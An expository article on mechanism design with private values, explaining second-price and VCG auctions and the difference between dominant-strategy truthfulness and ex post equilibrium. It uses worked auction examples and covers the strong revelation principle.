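# Ex post equilibrium and dominant-strategy truthfulness in mechanism design with private values

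## Mechanisms, private information and the second-price auction

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for a group decision when the people affected have information that the rule-writer, called the designer, lacks. A seller may want a painting to go to whoever values it most, but only the buyers know their values. The designer can ask people for their information, but their answers will depend on what they expect to gain from them. For example, a town may want to build a bridge only if it is worth more to the residents than it costs, but a resident who expects to be billed in proportion to the value he reports has a reason to understate it.

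According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages to each other or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Researchers at first cared mostly about how much communication and computing such systems needed. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced incentives by asking whether self-interested people would send the messages the designer was counting on.

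### Types, outcomes and payments

In *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, Feffer and Tokarski (2026) call the problem a designer faces the environment. It consists of the participants, the possible outcomes, what each participant might privately know, and what each outcome is then worth to them. The designer takes the environment as given and chooses the mechanism, which consists of the messages or moves open to each participant and the rule that turns them into an outcome and payments. In Feffer and Tokarski's example, one good can go to either of two people or to nobody. Under one mechanism, each person says yes or no, and a person gets the good only if they alone say yes. Under another mechanism for the same environment, nobody says anything and a coin toss decides.

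A participant's private information is their type, which usually amounts to how much each possible outcome is worth to them. Write $t_i$ for the type of participant $i$, $a$ for the outcome, $v_i(t_i, a)$ for what the outcome is worth to $i$, and $p_i$ for what $i$ pays. The payoff is value minus payment:

$$u_i = v_i(t_i, a) - p_i$$

Someone who values a painting at 10 and buys it for 7 has a payoff of 3. Someone who gets nothing and pays nothing has a payoff of 0. The formula assumes that money counts the same for a participant whatever the outcome and however much they have already spent. This is a fair approximation for a household buying a lamp, but a worse one for a firm near its credit limit.

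Payments matter because truthful reporting is hard to guarantee without them. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule can select any of them, and participants may rank them in any order. In that case, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, the only deterministic rule that never rewards a false ranking is dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite outcome. With payments, the designer can let a participant's report change the outcome and charge them for the change.

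The designer wants to carry out a social choice function, a rule $f$ that assigns an outcome to everyone's types. For example, $f$ might give the painting to the person who values it most, or build the bridge if the residents' values add up to more than its cost. The designer doesn't know the types, so she can't apply $f$ directly. She has to find a mechanism in which people acting in their own interests produce the outcome that $f$ prescribes.

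### Private and interdependent values

Writing participant $i$'s value as $v_i(t_i, a)$ assumes that it depends on $i$'s own type and on nobody else's. Economists call this assumption private values, and Feffer and Tokarski point out that it is a substantive restriction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2020) popular account of the 2020 economics prize illustrates it with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where hearing what the dinner is worth to somebody else does not change what it is worth to you.

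With interdependent values, learning another bidder's type can change a bidder's estimate of their own value. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) describes the standard example, an auction of the right to drill for oil. Each company has run its own geological tests, which give an imperfect estimate of the same oil, and would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results. Bidder $i$'s value must therefore be written $v_i(t_1, \dots, t_n, a)$, as a function of everyone's types. No bidder can then follow the advice "bid what it is worth to you" using only their own information.

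Private values need not be independent. Two collectors may have tastes shaped by the same fashion, so that a high value for one makes a high value for the other more likely. Their values are correlated but still private, as long as learning what the other thinks of the painting would not change how much either of them values it. A dealer who buys to resell does not have a private value, because the painting's worth to him depends on how much other people value it.

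### A bid is not a strategy

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies, for each type a participant might have, what to do at every point where they might have to act. "Bid your value", "bid two-thirds of your value" and "bid 7 whatever the item is worth to you" are all strategies, whereas a bid of 7 is a single action. Much confusion about honest bidding comes from treating a bid and a strategy as the same thing.

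When everyone acts once and at the same time, a strategy is a function from types to actions, as Nisan defines it in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Suppose a bidder's value can be 4, 7 or 10 and the permitted bids are also 4, 7 and 10. A strategy assigns one bid to each value, so there are $3^3 = 27$ strategies.

Suppose the bidders now call out their bids one after another. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) calls this a serial auction. The second bidder hears the opening bid before he bids, so his strategy must specify what he will do for each of his three values after each of three opening bids. That makes nine situations and $3^9 = 19{,}683$ strategies. For example, he can plan to bid his value after an opening bid of 4 and to bid spitefully after an opening bid of 10.

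The plan must also cover situations that would never come up if everyone behaved as expected. If the rules let people call any number, the second speaker needs a plan for an opening bid of 5, even though an honest bidder with a value of 4, 7 or 10 would never say 5. These situations matter because whether a participant should follow some piece of advice can depend on what the others would do in them.

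A direct mechanism is one in which each participant simultaneously reports a type and does nothing else. Every other mechanism is indirect, including an auction in which the price climbs until one bidder remains, the serial auction, and a negotiation in several rounds. "Direct" describes only the form of the message, so participants may still misreport their types. For example, a seller who asks for sealed reports of value and gives the painting free to whoever reports the highest is using a direct mechanism, but everybody will report an enormous number.

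### The sealed second-price auction

Three people want a painting. It is worth 10 to bidder 1, 7 to bidder 2 and 4 to bidder 3, and each knows only their own value. The seller wants it to go to bidder 1. Giving it away free fails for the reason above. If the winner instead pays what they bid, a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even when she wins, so she will bid lower. Bidder 1 would like to bid just above 7, but she does not know that bidder 2's value is 7.

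In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey worked out how far a bidder should shade her bid in a simple first-price auction. If all $N$ bidders believe that everyone's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some known maximum, then bidding $\frac{N-1}{N}$ of one's value is the best reply to others who do the same. With three bidders, that is two-thirds. The right bid generally changes if the number of rivals, the shared belief about their values, or the rivals' strategy changes.

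His alternative was to keep the sealed bids, give the object to the highest bidder, and charge the winner the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, bidder 1 wins and pays 7, for a payoff of 3. The other two get 0. Could any of them have done better with another bid?

If the other bids are 7 and 4, bidder 1 wins the painting at a price of 7 with any bid above 7, so her payoff is 3 whether she bids 8, 10 or 50. If she bids below 7, she loses and her payoff is 0. If she bids exactly 7, she ties and may lose. She can't lower the price, because her own bid does not set it.

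Bidder 2 faces a top rival bid of 10. Any bid below 10 leaves his payoff at zero, as it is now. If he bids more than 10, he wins but pays 10 for a painting worth 7 to him, a loss of 3. Bidder 3 is in the same position, but his loss would be 6.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Let a bidder's value be $w$ and let $p$ be the highest of the other bids. She gets $w - p$ if she wins and 0 if she loses, and her own bid affects only whether she wins.

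- If $p < w$, winning is worth having, and a bid of $w$ wins.
- If $p > w$, winning would cost more than the painting is worth, and a bid of $w$ loses.
- If $p = w$, both give 0 and the bid doesn't matter.

So a bid of $w$ always gets her the better of two outcomes, winning at price $p$ or losing, and she does not need to know $p$ to place it. It also does not matter whether her rivals bid honestly, by mistake or out of malice. Vickrey thought one of the method's main advantages was that bidders need not study the market or each other, "at a considerable saving in mental strain."

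His one condition was that the bidders do not collude. If bidder 1 pays bidder 2 not to bid, the price drops from 7 to 4 and the pair have 3 more to share. The case argument considers only one bidder changing their own bid, so it does not rule out gains for two bidders who change theirs together, at the seller's expense.

### What it means to implement a rule

A mechanism implements a social choice function $f$ if it has an equilibrium, with strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$, whose outcome is $f(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ for every combination of types. In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing only their own strategy. The strongest version of this requirement is that each strategy is best whatever the others do. A weaker version is that it is best whatever the others' types are, provided they follow their own strategies. The weakest is that it is best on average given the participant's beliefs.

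The second-price auction implements the rule "the highest value wins" through honest bidding. In Vickrey's simple case, the pay-your-bid auction implements the same rule without honest bidding. Everyone bids two-thirds of their value, so the bidder with the highest value still bids the most and wins the painting.

The definition asks for *some* equilibrium that does the job. As Nisan notes, it allows others to exist, with other outcomes.

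### From one painting to any decision

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s, and the result carries all three names: the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. Each participant reports a value for every possible outcome. Write $\hat v_j(a)$ for the value that $j$ reports for outcome $a$. The designer picks the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each participant

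$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(a^*)$$

The left-hand term is the highest total value the others could get if $i$ were absent, and the right-hand term is the total value they get with $i$ present. The payment is therefore the loss that $i$'s presence causes the others. With one painting and bids of 10, 7 and 4, the others would get 7 without bidder 1 and get 0 with her, so she pays 7. The second-price auction is therefore VCG with a single good.

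Two goods make the formula do some work. Bidder 1 values good a at 10, good b at 4 and the pair at 12. Bidder 2 values a at 10, b at 5 and the pair at 14. The seller compares the ways of handing both goods out:

| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| b | a | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| both | nothing | 12 |
| nothing | both | 14 |

Bidder 1 gets a and bidder 2 gets b. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have had both goods, worth 14 to him, but now has one worth 5, so bidder 1 pays 14 − 5 = 9. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would have had goods worth 12 to her, but now has one worth 10, so bidder 2 pays 12 − 10 = 2. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives the same two payment formulas for the general case of two bidders who split two goods.

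The payoffs are 1 and 3, and neither bidder can improve on them. Given bidder 2's report, bidder 1 in effect faces prices of 9 for a, 4 for b and 14 for the pair. Her payoffs from buying would be 1, 0 and −2, so a is her best purchase. Bidder 2 faces prices of 8 for a, 2 for b and 12 for the pair, with payoffs of 2, 3 and 2, so b is his best purchase even though he values a twice as much. Each bidder's report determines what that bidder buys, and only the other bidder's report affects the prices.

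The general proof takes a few lines. Subtract the payment from $i$'s true value and the payoff is

$$v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(a^*) - \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(b)$$

The last term does not contain $i$'s report, so $i$ cannot affect it. The first two add up to the total value of the outcome, counting $i$'s true value and the others' reported ones. The designer maximises the total of the *reported* values. If $i$ reports truthfully, the two totals are the same, so the designer chooses the outcome that is best for $i$, and no other report can make $i$ better off. As with one painting, this holds whether or not the others' reports are true.

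The same formula covers the bridge. Suppose it costs 100 and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total of 120 exceeds the cost, so the town builds it, and each resident pays the cost minus what the others reported, which comes to 30, 20 and 10. If the first resident claimed a value of only 20 to save money, the total would fall to 90, the town wouldn't build the bridge, and he would lose a gain of 20. If he claimed 500, he would still pay 30. But the town collects only 60 towards the cost of 100. A seller can even collect nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two licences in which one bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others will each pay $2 billion for one. The two single-licence bidders win, and both pay zero.

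Under VCG, participants who report their true values will not regret it. The argument for this treated the other reports as fixed. Suppose the seller of the painting keeps the second-price rule but has the three bidders call their bids aloud in turn. The highest bidder still wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the seller can still advise everyone to bid their value. But later bids may now depend on earlier ones, so the price bidder 1 faces is no longer fixed before she bids. This raises the question of what the designer promises when she tells someone to be honest.

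## Two promises: dominant strategies and ex post equilibrium

A seller who tells a bidder "bid your value and you won't regret it" may mean that honesty is best whatever the other bidders do, or only that it is best as long as they are honest too. The stronger promise holds in a sealed second-price auction, but only the weaker one holds if the bidders call out their bids in turn.

### Two inequalities

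Let $s_i$ be the strategy that the designer recommends to participant $i$. It prescribes a line of play, $s_i(t_i)$, for each type $t_i$, covering every situation she might meet. Let $x_i$ be any line of play that the rules allow. The subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". The payoff $u_i(t_i;\, x_i, x_{-i})$ is what participant $i$ gets when her type is $t_i$, she follows $x_i$, and the others follow $x_{-i}$.

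The strategy $s_i$ is dominant if, for every $t_i$, every $x_i$ and every $x_{-i}$,

$$u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, x_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, x_i,\, x_{-i})$$

The strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$ form an ex post equilibrium if, for every participant $i$, every $t_i$, every $x_i$ and every $t_{-i}$,

$$u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, s_{-i}(t_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, x_i,\, s_{-i}(t_{-i}))$$

The two promises differ only in what the other participants may do. Under dominance, they may take any actions $x_{-i}$. In an ex post equilibrium, they may have any types $t_{-i}$, but each takes the action her strategy prescribes for her type. The participant's own alternatives $x_i$ are unrestricted in both. As Nisan explains, ex post equilibrium lets a participant ignore her rivals' types but not the form of their strategies, while dominance lets her ignore both.

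If everybody's recommended strategy is dominant, the strategies form an ex post equilibrium, because $s_{-i}(t_{-i})$ is always one of the things the others could do. But an ex post equilibrium need not consist of dominant strategies.

Bayesian equilibrium is weaker than both, since the recommended strategy only has to be best on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, s_{-i}(t_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;\, x_i,\, s_{-i}(t_{-i}))\big]$$

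The average is over $t_{-i}$, weighted by $i$'s beliefs given her own type. In Vickrey's pay-your-bid auction, everyone bidding two-thirds of their value is an equilibrium of this kind. With values of 10, 7 and 4, the bids are about 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67, and bidder 1 wins with a payoff of about 3.33. If she then learned the other values, she would wish she had bid just over 4.67, for a payoff of almost 5.33. Her bid was optimal given her beliefs, but not given the other bidders' actual values.

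An ex post equilibrium remains an equilibrium if participants' beliefs change. If a strategy is best against each combination of types separately, it is also best on average, however the participant weights the combinations. In *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001) therefore suggest also calling ex post solutions "probability-independent solutions".

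Beliefs are useful to a designer only if she also assumes something about how people play. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, proved that if honesty in a direct mechanism is best on average over the others' types, whatever strategies the others use, then honesty is dominant. The others might make the same reports whatever their types. The average then involves only those reports, so honesty must be best against them, and the same argument applies to every other set of reports.

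### The serial auction

Dobzinski and colleagues use the serial second-price auction to show the difference between the two promises. Suppose there are two bidders, and bidder 1 values the painting at 10 and bids first. Bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if bidder 1 bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise.

If bidder 1 bids her value, she wins, pays 9 and has a payoff of 1. If she bids 11 or 3 instead, she wins, pays nothing and has a payoff of 10. Against this rival, bidding her value is the worst of her winning bids, so truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy.

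*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) gives a less extreme example. Bidder 2 plans to bid 1, unless bidder 1 bids exactly 1, in which case he will bid 0.99. If bidder 1's value is above 1, she does better by bidding 1 than by bidding her value, though she saves only 0.01. Truthful bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy, since a dominant strategy must be optimal against every strategy the other bidder could use.

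No other bid is dominant for bidder 1 either. For any bid $b$, suppose bidder 2 plans to outbid her if she bids exactly $b$ and to bid 0 otherwise. Then $b$ earns her nothing, while any other positive bid wins the painting for free. But nobody moves after the last bidder, so the bid he has heard is a fixed price to him, and bidding his value is a best reply whatever that price is.

It is still an ex post equilibrium for both bidders to bid honestly. If bidder 2's value is 9 and he is honest, he bids 9 whether he has heard bidder 1 bid 3, 10 or 11. Bidder 1 therefore faces a price of 9 whatever she bids, and bidding honestly gives her a payoff of 1, the most she can get. If bidder 2's value is 12, she faces a price of 12 and is better off losing. The argument from the sealed auction applies to each value bidder 2 might have.

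If values and bids can again only be 4, 7 or 10, a second bidder with a given value has $3^3 = 27$ lines of play, one for each way of assigning a bid to the three opening bids he might hear. Only three of them are honest play by some type, namely always bidding 4, always bidding 7 and always bidding 10. Checking the ex post condition for bidder 1 means trying her bids against those three, while checking dominance means trying them against all 27. One of the 27 is "bid 7 after an opening bid of 10, and 4 after anything else". Against it, a bidder 1 with a value of 10 makes 3 by bidding honestly and 6 by opening with 7.

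### Three ways to run the same auction

Besides taking sealed or serial bids, the seller can run a rising clock auction. The price climbs from zero, each bidder stays in until she leaves for good, and the last one left pays the price at which her final rival quit. If everyone plays honestly, all three formats produce the same winner and the same price.

| Format | What rivals can react to | Is honesty an ex post equilibrium? | Is honesty dominant? |
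|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Rising clock | Whether a bidder is still in | Yes | Yes |
| Serial bids | The exact amount of each earlier bid | Yes | Only for the last bidder |

The sealed case is simple, because rivals who see nothing cannot make their bids depend on hers.

In the clock auction, rivals can see whether bidder 1 is still in, so the argument has one more step. An honest bidder 1 stays in until the price reaches 10. If she instead plans to leave at some other price $q$, rivals see no difference until the price reaches the lower of $q$ and 10, because she is still in either way. They therefore behave the same way up to that point, whatever their plans.

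- If $q$ is below 10, leaving at $q$ gives her 0 for certain. Staying gives her a chance to win for less than 10, and she can still leave later with 0.
- If $q$ is above 10, the extra time can only win her the painting for 10 or more.

With three or more bidders, the others can react after she drops out, but by then her payoff is fixed at 0. The clock auction also satisfies obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than dominance that concerns how easily a bidder can see that honesty is best.

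The result depends on bidders learning little from the clock. Suppose instead that they shout prices, so each can respond to how the other bids. Bidder 2 plans to quit if bidder 1 opens at 5, and otherwise to match her bids up to 9. If bidder 1 raises the price in small steps, she wins at about 9, for a profit of about 1. If she opens at 5, she wins at that price, for a profit of 5.

By the taxation principle, which Dobzinski relies on, the amount a participant pays for a given allocation in an ex post equilibrium depends only on the others' types. If two types of the same bidder won the same goods against the same rivals at different prices, the type paying more would gain by playing as the other does. The others' types therefore fix a price list, and the participant ends up with her best purchase from it. In the serial auction, when bidder 2 is honest, bidder 1 faces a single price, which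 is bidder 2's value. If bidder 2 instead answers an opening bid of 10 with 9 and any other bid with 0, the price depends on what bidder 1 bids.

### Why the two promises coincide in a direct mechanism

In a simultaneous direct mechanism with private values, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium if and only if it is dominant. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved this in 1979.

Suppose truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium, and let the others send any reports $r_{-i}$, honest or not. Each report is itself a possible type, so imagine a second group of participants whose true types are $r_{-i}$ and who report them honestly. By the ex post condition, honesty is $i$'s best reply to the second group. Participant $i$ has the same payoffs against both groups, because the mechanism receives the same reports and, with private values, the others' true types do not affect her payoff. Honesty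 is therefore her best reply to the first group too. Since $r_{-i}$ was arbitrary, honesty is dominant. Conversely, if honesty is dominant, it is a best reply to any reports, including honest ones, so truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium.

The proof uses three assumptions. The first, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call a plausibility condition, is that participants can report only types that somebody might have. Suppose a seller offers a painting in a second-price auction where the possible values are 4, 7 and 10, but the bidding form accepts any number. The rules add that if bidder 2 writes a number other than these three, he is excluded, and bidder 1 gets the painting free if she wrote 4 and nothing otherwise. Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium, because an honest bidder 2 never triggers this clause and he gains nothing by triggering it. But honesty is not a dominant strategy,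 because if bidder 2 writes 5, a bidder 1 with value 7 or 10 does better by writing 4.

The second assumption is that reports are simultaneous. *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding* (2008) shows what changes when bidders report in turn. Sequential bidding can still be treated as a simultaneous game, but each bidder then submits a function from the earlier bids to his own bid instead of a single type. Honest bidders submit only constant functions, so most of the available messages are not the honest message of any type.

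The third assumption is private values. If bidder 1's value depends on what bidder 2 knows, then bidder 1 faces a different situation when bidder 2 makes a false report than when bidder 2 makes the same report honestly.

Nisan proves a more general statement. If a simultaneous game with private values has an ex post equilibrium, deleting every action that no type uses in it makes the equilibrium strategies dominant in the remaining game. In the badly drafted auction, this means deleting every number except 4, 7 and 10 from the bidding form. In the serial auction, if bidder 2's plan is written as a single message, the deletion leaves him with three of his 27 plans, each of which amounts to a sealed bid. The revelation principle for ex post equilibrium builds on this step.

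### What the words mean

"Ex post" means "after the fact", and here the fact is everyone's type. Holzman and colleagues explain that players who learned the true state after choosing their actions would not regret them. This covers surprises about what rivals want, but not about how they behave. If bidder 1 opened honestly in the serial auction, paid 9, and then learned of bidder 2's plan, bidder 1 would have good reason for regret, but honesty would still be an ex post equilibrium.

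Authors use different names for the two promises. "Truthful" in computer science usually means that honesty is dominant, but Dobzinski states in his 2016 paper that he uses it for ex post equilibrium. Dobzinski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some papers on how much communication mechanisms need blur the distinction. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call a mechanism "incentive compatible" if honesty is an ex post equilibrium and "strongly incentive compatible" if honesty is dominant. More recent papers often use EPIC, for ex post incentive compatible, and DSIC, for dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

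A dominant strategy can tie with other strategies, because the inequality is $\ge$ and not $>$. In the sealed auction, for example, every winning bid gives the winner the same payoff. Some game theory textbooks also require a weakly dominant strategy to do strictly better than each alternative in at least one case. Without that condition, a participant can have several dominant strategies.

Economists often write that ex post and dominant-strategy implementation are equivalent with private values, as in *Robust mechanism design* (2005). This equivalence concerns which social choice functions some mechanism can implement. A particular mechanism can still have an honest ex post equilibrium without making honesty dominant, as in the serial auction.

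### Where the concept came from

Ex post equilibrium had an earlier name. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet used "uniform equilibrium" for strategies that form a Nash equilibrium (nobody gains by deviating alone) for every possible combination of types. They used it to analyse participants who know which types the others might have but attach no probabilities to them. They credited the underlying notion of incentive compatibility mainly to Hurwicz's 1972 work.

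Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, studied the related problem of judging whether a decision rule is efficient when people have private information. They compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ partly in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare. The "ex post" in ex post equilibrium also refers to a stage, when everyone's type is known.

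Dobzinski and colleagues credit the definition of ex post equilibrium to Cremer and McLean (1985), who used the phrase "ex post Nash" equilibrium in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*. Cremer and McLean asked when a seller can extract the buyers' entire gain from trade, and they let each buyer's value depend on the other buyers' characteristics as well as his own. Honesty is then seldom dominant, even in a direct mechanism. For example, an oil company that reports its own test results honestly may overpay if a rival with a dry test reports a rich one. The seller can usually promise only that honesty is best if the others are honest. The phrase therefore entered economics through interdependent values, where the two promises differ most.

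### Is the awkward bidder absurd?

A bidder 2 who bids 9 after hearing 10, and 0 after hearing anything else, seems unlikely to exist in practice. Dobzinski calls such strategies "crazy", and Dobzinski and colleagues call them "unreasonable". Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, describe "bizarre" strategies that do not maximise the player's own payoff. If nobody plays such strategies, a designer loses little by settling for an ex post equilibrium.

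The description does not fit, however, if the painting is worth nothing to bidder 2. After an opening bid of 10 he bids 9 and loses, and after any other opening he bids 0. He pays nothing either way and could not have done better. The plan that looked irrational is a dominant strategy for him, because dominance allows ties.

Spite makes a similar plan natural. Suppose bidder 2 wants the painting if he can have it for less than his value, and otherwise wants the winner to pay as much as possible. If bidder 1's opening bid is below his value, he bids his value and wins. Otherwise he bids just under her bid and loses, which also costs him nothing. But bidder 1 now pays almost exactly what she bids when she wins, so for her the second-price auction has become a pay-your-bid auction. If she values the painting at 10 and thinks bidder 2's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10,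 an honest bid earns her almost nothing, while a bid of 5 wins half the time and earns 2.5 on average. Her best bid again depends on her guess about her rivals, which Vickrey's rule was meant to prevent.

Collusion can produce the same behaviour. The seller's accomplice would also bid just under whatever he heard. Two bidders who expect to meet at many sales might agree that an opening bid of 11 means "leave this one to me and I will leave you the next", while 10 means no deal. Bidder 2 could commit to such a rule by giving an agent written instructions. Confusion can also make his bid depend on hers. A novice who takes the opening bid as evidence of the painting's worth might bid nine-tenths of whatever he hears. Against him, an honest bid of 10 earns bidder 1 a payoff of 1, while an opening bid of 2 earns her 8.2.

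Designers still have good reasons to ignore many of these plans. Bidder 1 can exploit bidder 2's plan only if she knows it or can guess it. For every rival who punishes a bid of 10 and rewards 11, one can imagine another who does the reverse. With no reason to expect one more than the other, she has no reason to bid anything other than her true value, and no other bid is dominant either. Dobzinski considers ex post equilibrium the more appropriate standard for mechanisms with several rounds. Requiring dominant strategies in such mechanisms can greatly increase how much participants must communicate.

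This defence works only for plans that bidder 1 has no reason to expect. Even without knowing bidder 2, she may suspect that a spiteful loser or a shill for the seller will push the price up to her bid, so she can foresee that the advice to bid honestly is bad. In a sealed auction, her best bid remains 10. The same spiteful rival can still cost her money, but he has to bid without hearing her bid, and he risks winning a painting he does not want at a price above its value to him.

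A seller who worries about such rivals can therefore collect the bids privately. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that the participants must then trust whoever runs the mechanism not to leak their messages, and the channel must be secure. If bidder 1 suspects that the auctioneer will show her envelope to bidder 2 before he writes his bid, she faces the same situation as in the serial auction.

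## The revelation principle with private values, and where it stops

With private values, for any mechanism that has an ex post equilibrium, the designer can write a direct mechanism that gives the same outcomes and payments and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. This is a strong form of the revelation principle. For example, in a second-price auction where bidders call out their bids in turn, bidding one's value is an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because later bidders can react to earlier bids. If the bids are sealed instead, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, and when everyone does so, the same bidder wins at the same price as in the open auction.

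### Copying an equilibrium

In the pay-your-bid auction, the three bidders each bid two-thirds of their value. Suppose the seller now hires a clerk who asks each bidder for their value and bids two-thirds of the reported amount for them. If everyone reports honestly, bidder 1, whose value is 10, still wins and pays about 6.67.

Bidder 1 has no reason to lie. If she reports 9, the clerk bids 6 for her. She could have bid 6 in the old auction, but given her beliefs about her rivals, 6.67 was at least as good. The same reasoning applies to any other lie, because the clerk would only place a bid she could have placed herself.

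The same construction works for any mechanism and any equilibrium $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Participants report types $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the clerk plays $s_i(r_i)$ for each of them, and the old rules determine the outcome and the payments. A participant who falsely reports $r_i$ gets what she would have got by playing $s_i(r_i)$ in the old mechanism. She could not gain from that in the old equilibrium, so honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism. This is the ordinary revelation principle, which Schwartz and Wen (2008), in *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation*, state for Bayesian equilibrium. A designer can use a direct mechanism in which people report truthfully to achieve anything she can achieve in a Bayesian equilibrium.

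Truthful reporting in the direct mechanism is the same kind of equilibrium as the original strategies were. It is dominant if they were dominant, and only best on average if that was all they were.

The revelation principle originated in work on dominant strategies. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied game forms, which are games with outcomes but no preferences attached to them. He proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players want, and he derived his theorem about voting from this. The two subjects connect because, if voters had dominant strategies in some complicated procedure, a clerk could collect their rankings and play those strategies for them. The voters would then face a ballot on which honesty was always best.

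*The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) generalized the construction behind the revelation principle. It calls a direct mechanism equivalent to another mechanism if truth-telling is always an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome as the equilibrium the designer started from. It proves that every mechanism with dominant strategies has an equivalent direct mechanism in which truth-telling is dominant. If participants have several dominant strategies, the designer chooses one for each type, and the direct mechanism uses that one. The direct mechanism may also have equilibria that the original lacked.

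### The strong form

Dasgupta and colleagues showed that any social choice function implementable in dominant strategies can also be implemented by a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy. With private values, the same conclusion holds under the weaker assumption that the function is implementable in ex post equilibrium.

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be an ex post equilibrium of some mechanism, and let the clerk play these strategies for whatever types people report. Fix a participant $i$ with true type $t_i$. The others have true types $t_{-i}$ but may report anything, so call their reports $r_{-i}$. If $i$ is honest, the clerk plays $s_i(t_i)$ for her and $s_{-i}(r_{-i})$ for the others, and her payoff is

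$$u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, s_{-i}(r_{-i}))$$

If she reports some other type $r_i$, her payoff is

$$u_i(t_i;\, s_i(r_i),\, s_{-i}(r_{-i}))$$

The others' reports may be lies, but each one is a type that somebody could have. The clerk therefore plays for them exactly as honest people of types $r_{-i}$ would have played in the old mechanism. The ex post condition covers every combination of types, including the one in which $i$ has type $t_i$ and the others have types $r_{-i}$. For that combination, it says that for every line of play $x_i$,

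$$u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, s_{-i}(r_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, x_i,\, s_{-i}(r_{-i}))$$

One possible choice of $x_i$ is $s_i(r_i)$, which makes the right-hand side the payoff from the false report $r_i$, so reporting truthfully is at least as good. Since this holds for every $r_i$ and $r_{-i}$, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

The proof needs private values at one step, where it applies the ex post condition. That condition compares $i$'s payoffs when the others' true types are $r_{-i}$, but their true types are $t_{-i}$. With private values, the others' types affect her payoff only through how they play, and the clerk plays the same way in both cases, so the inequality still holds. With interdependent values, her payoff would be $u_i(t_i, t_{-i};\, \cdot)$, and an inequality about $u_i(t_i, r_{-i};\, \cdot)$ would not imply the corresponding inequality for it.

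If everyone reports truthfully, the clerk plays $s_i(t_i)$ for each participant, as they would have done themselves. The two mechanisms therefore produce the same outcomes, and Nisan stresses that this includes payments.

In the serial auction, the clerk takes one reported value from each bidder and calls out both bids. Bidder 2 might like to answer an opening bid of 10 with 9 and any other opening bid with 0, but no report would make the clerk do that. Each report gives him a fixed bid, so the serial auction becomes a sealed one. Truthful reporting becomes dominant because bidder 2 can no longer make his bid depend on the opening bid.

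The strong form of the revelation principle extends impossibility results for truthful direct mechanisms to any procedure with an ex post equilibrium. Suppose the owner of a lamp values it at 4 and a buyer values it at 10. In Nisan's version of VCG for this case, the buyer pays 4 and the owner receives 10, so an outsider has to add 6. Nisan shows that if each value can lie anywhere in a common range, every truthful direct mechanism needs such a subsidy, provided that the lamp changes hands whenever the buyer values it more and nobody ends up worse off than without a deal. Under the same conditions, a procedure with offers and counter-offers over several days could not avoid the subsidy in an ex post equilibrium either. If it could, a clerk could ask both sides for their values and play the equilibrium strategies for them, which would be a truthful direct mechanism of the kind Nisan rules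 out.

The strong form also narrows the set of mechanisms a designer has to consider. By the taxation principle, the others' types determine each participant's price list. Schwartz and Wen prove that, in allocation problems where higher types value each extra unit more, every direct mechanism in which honesty is dominant sets a price for each unit, such as 10 for the first and 15 for the second, and may add a fixed charge. By the strong form, a designer who would accept an ex post equilibrium in such a problem also needs to consider only these schedules.

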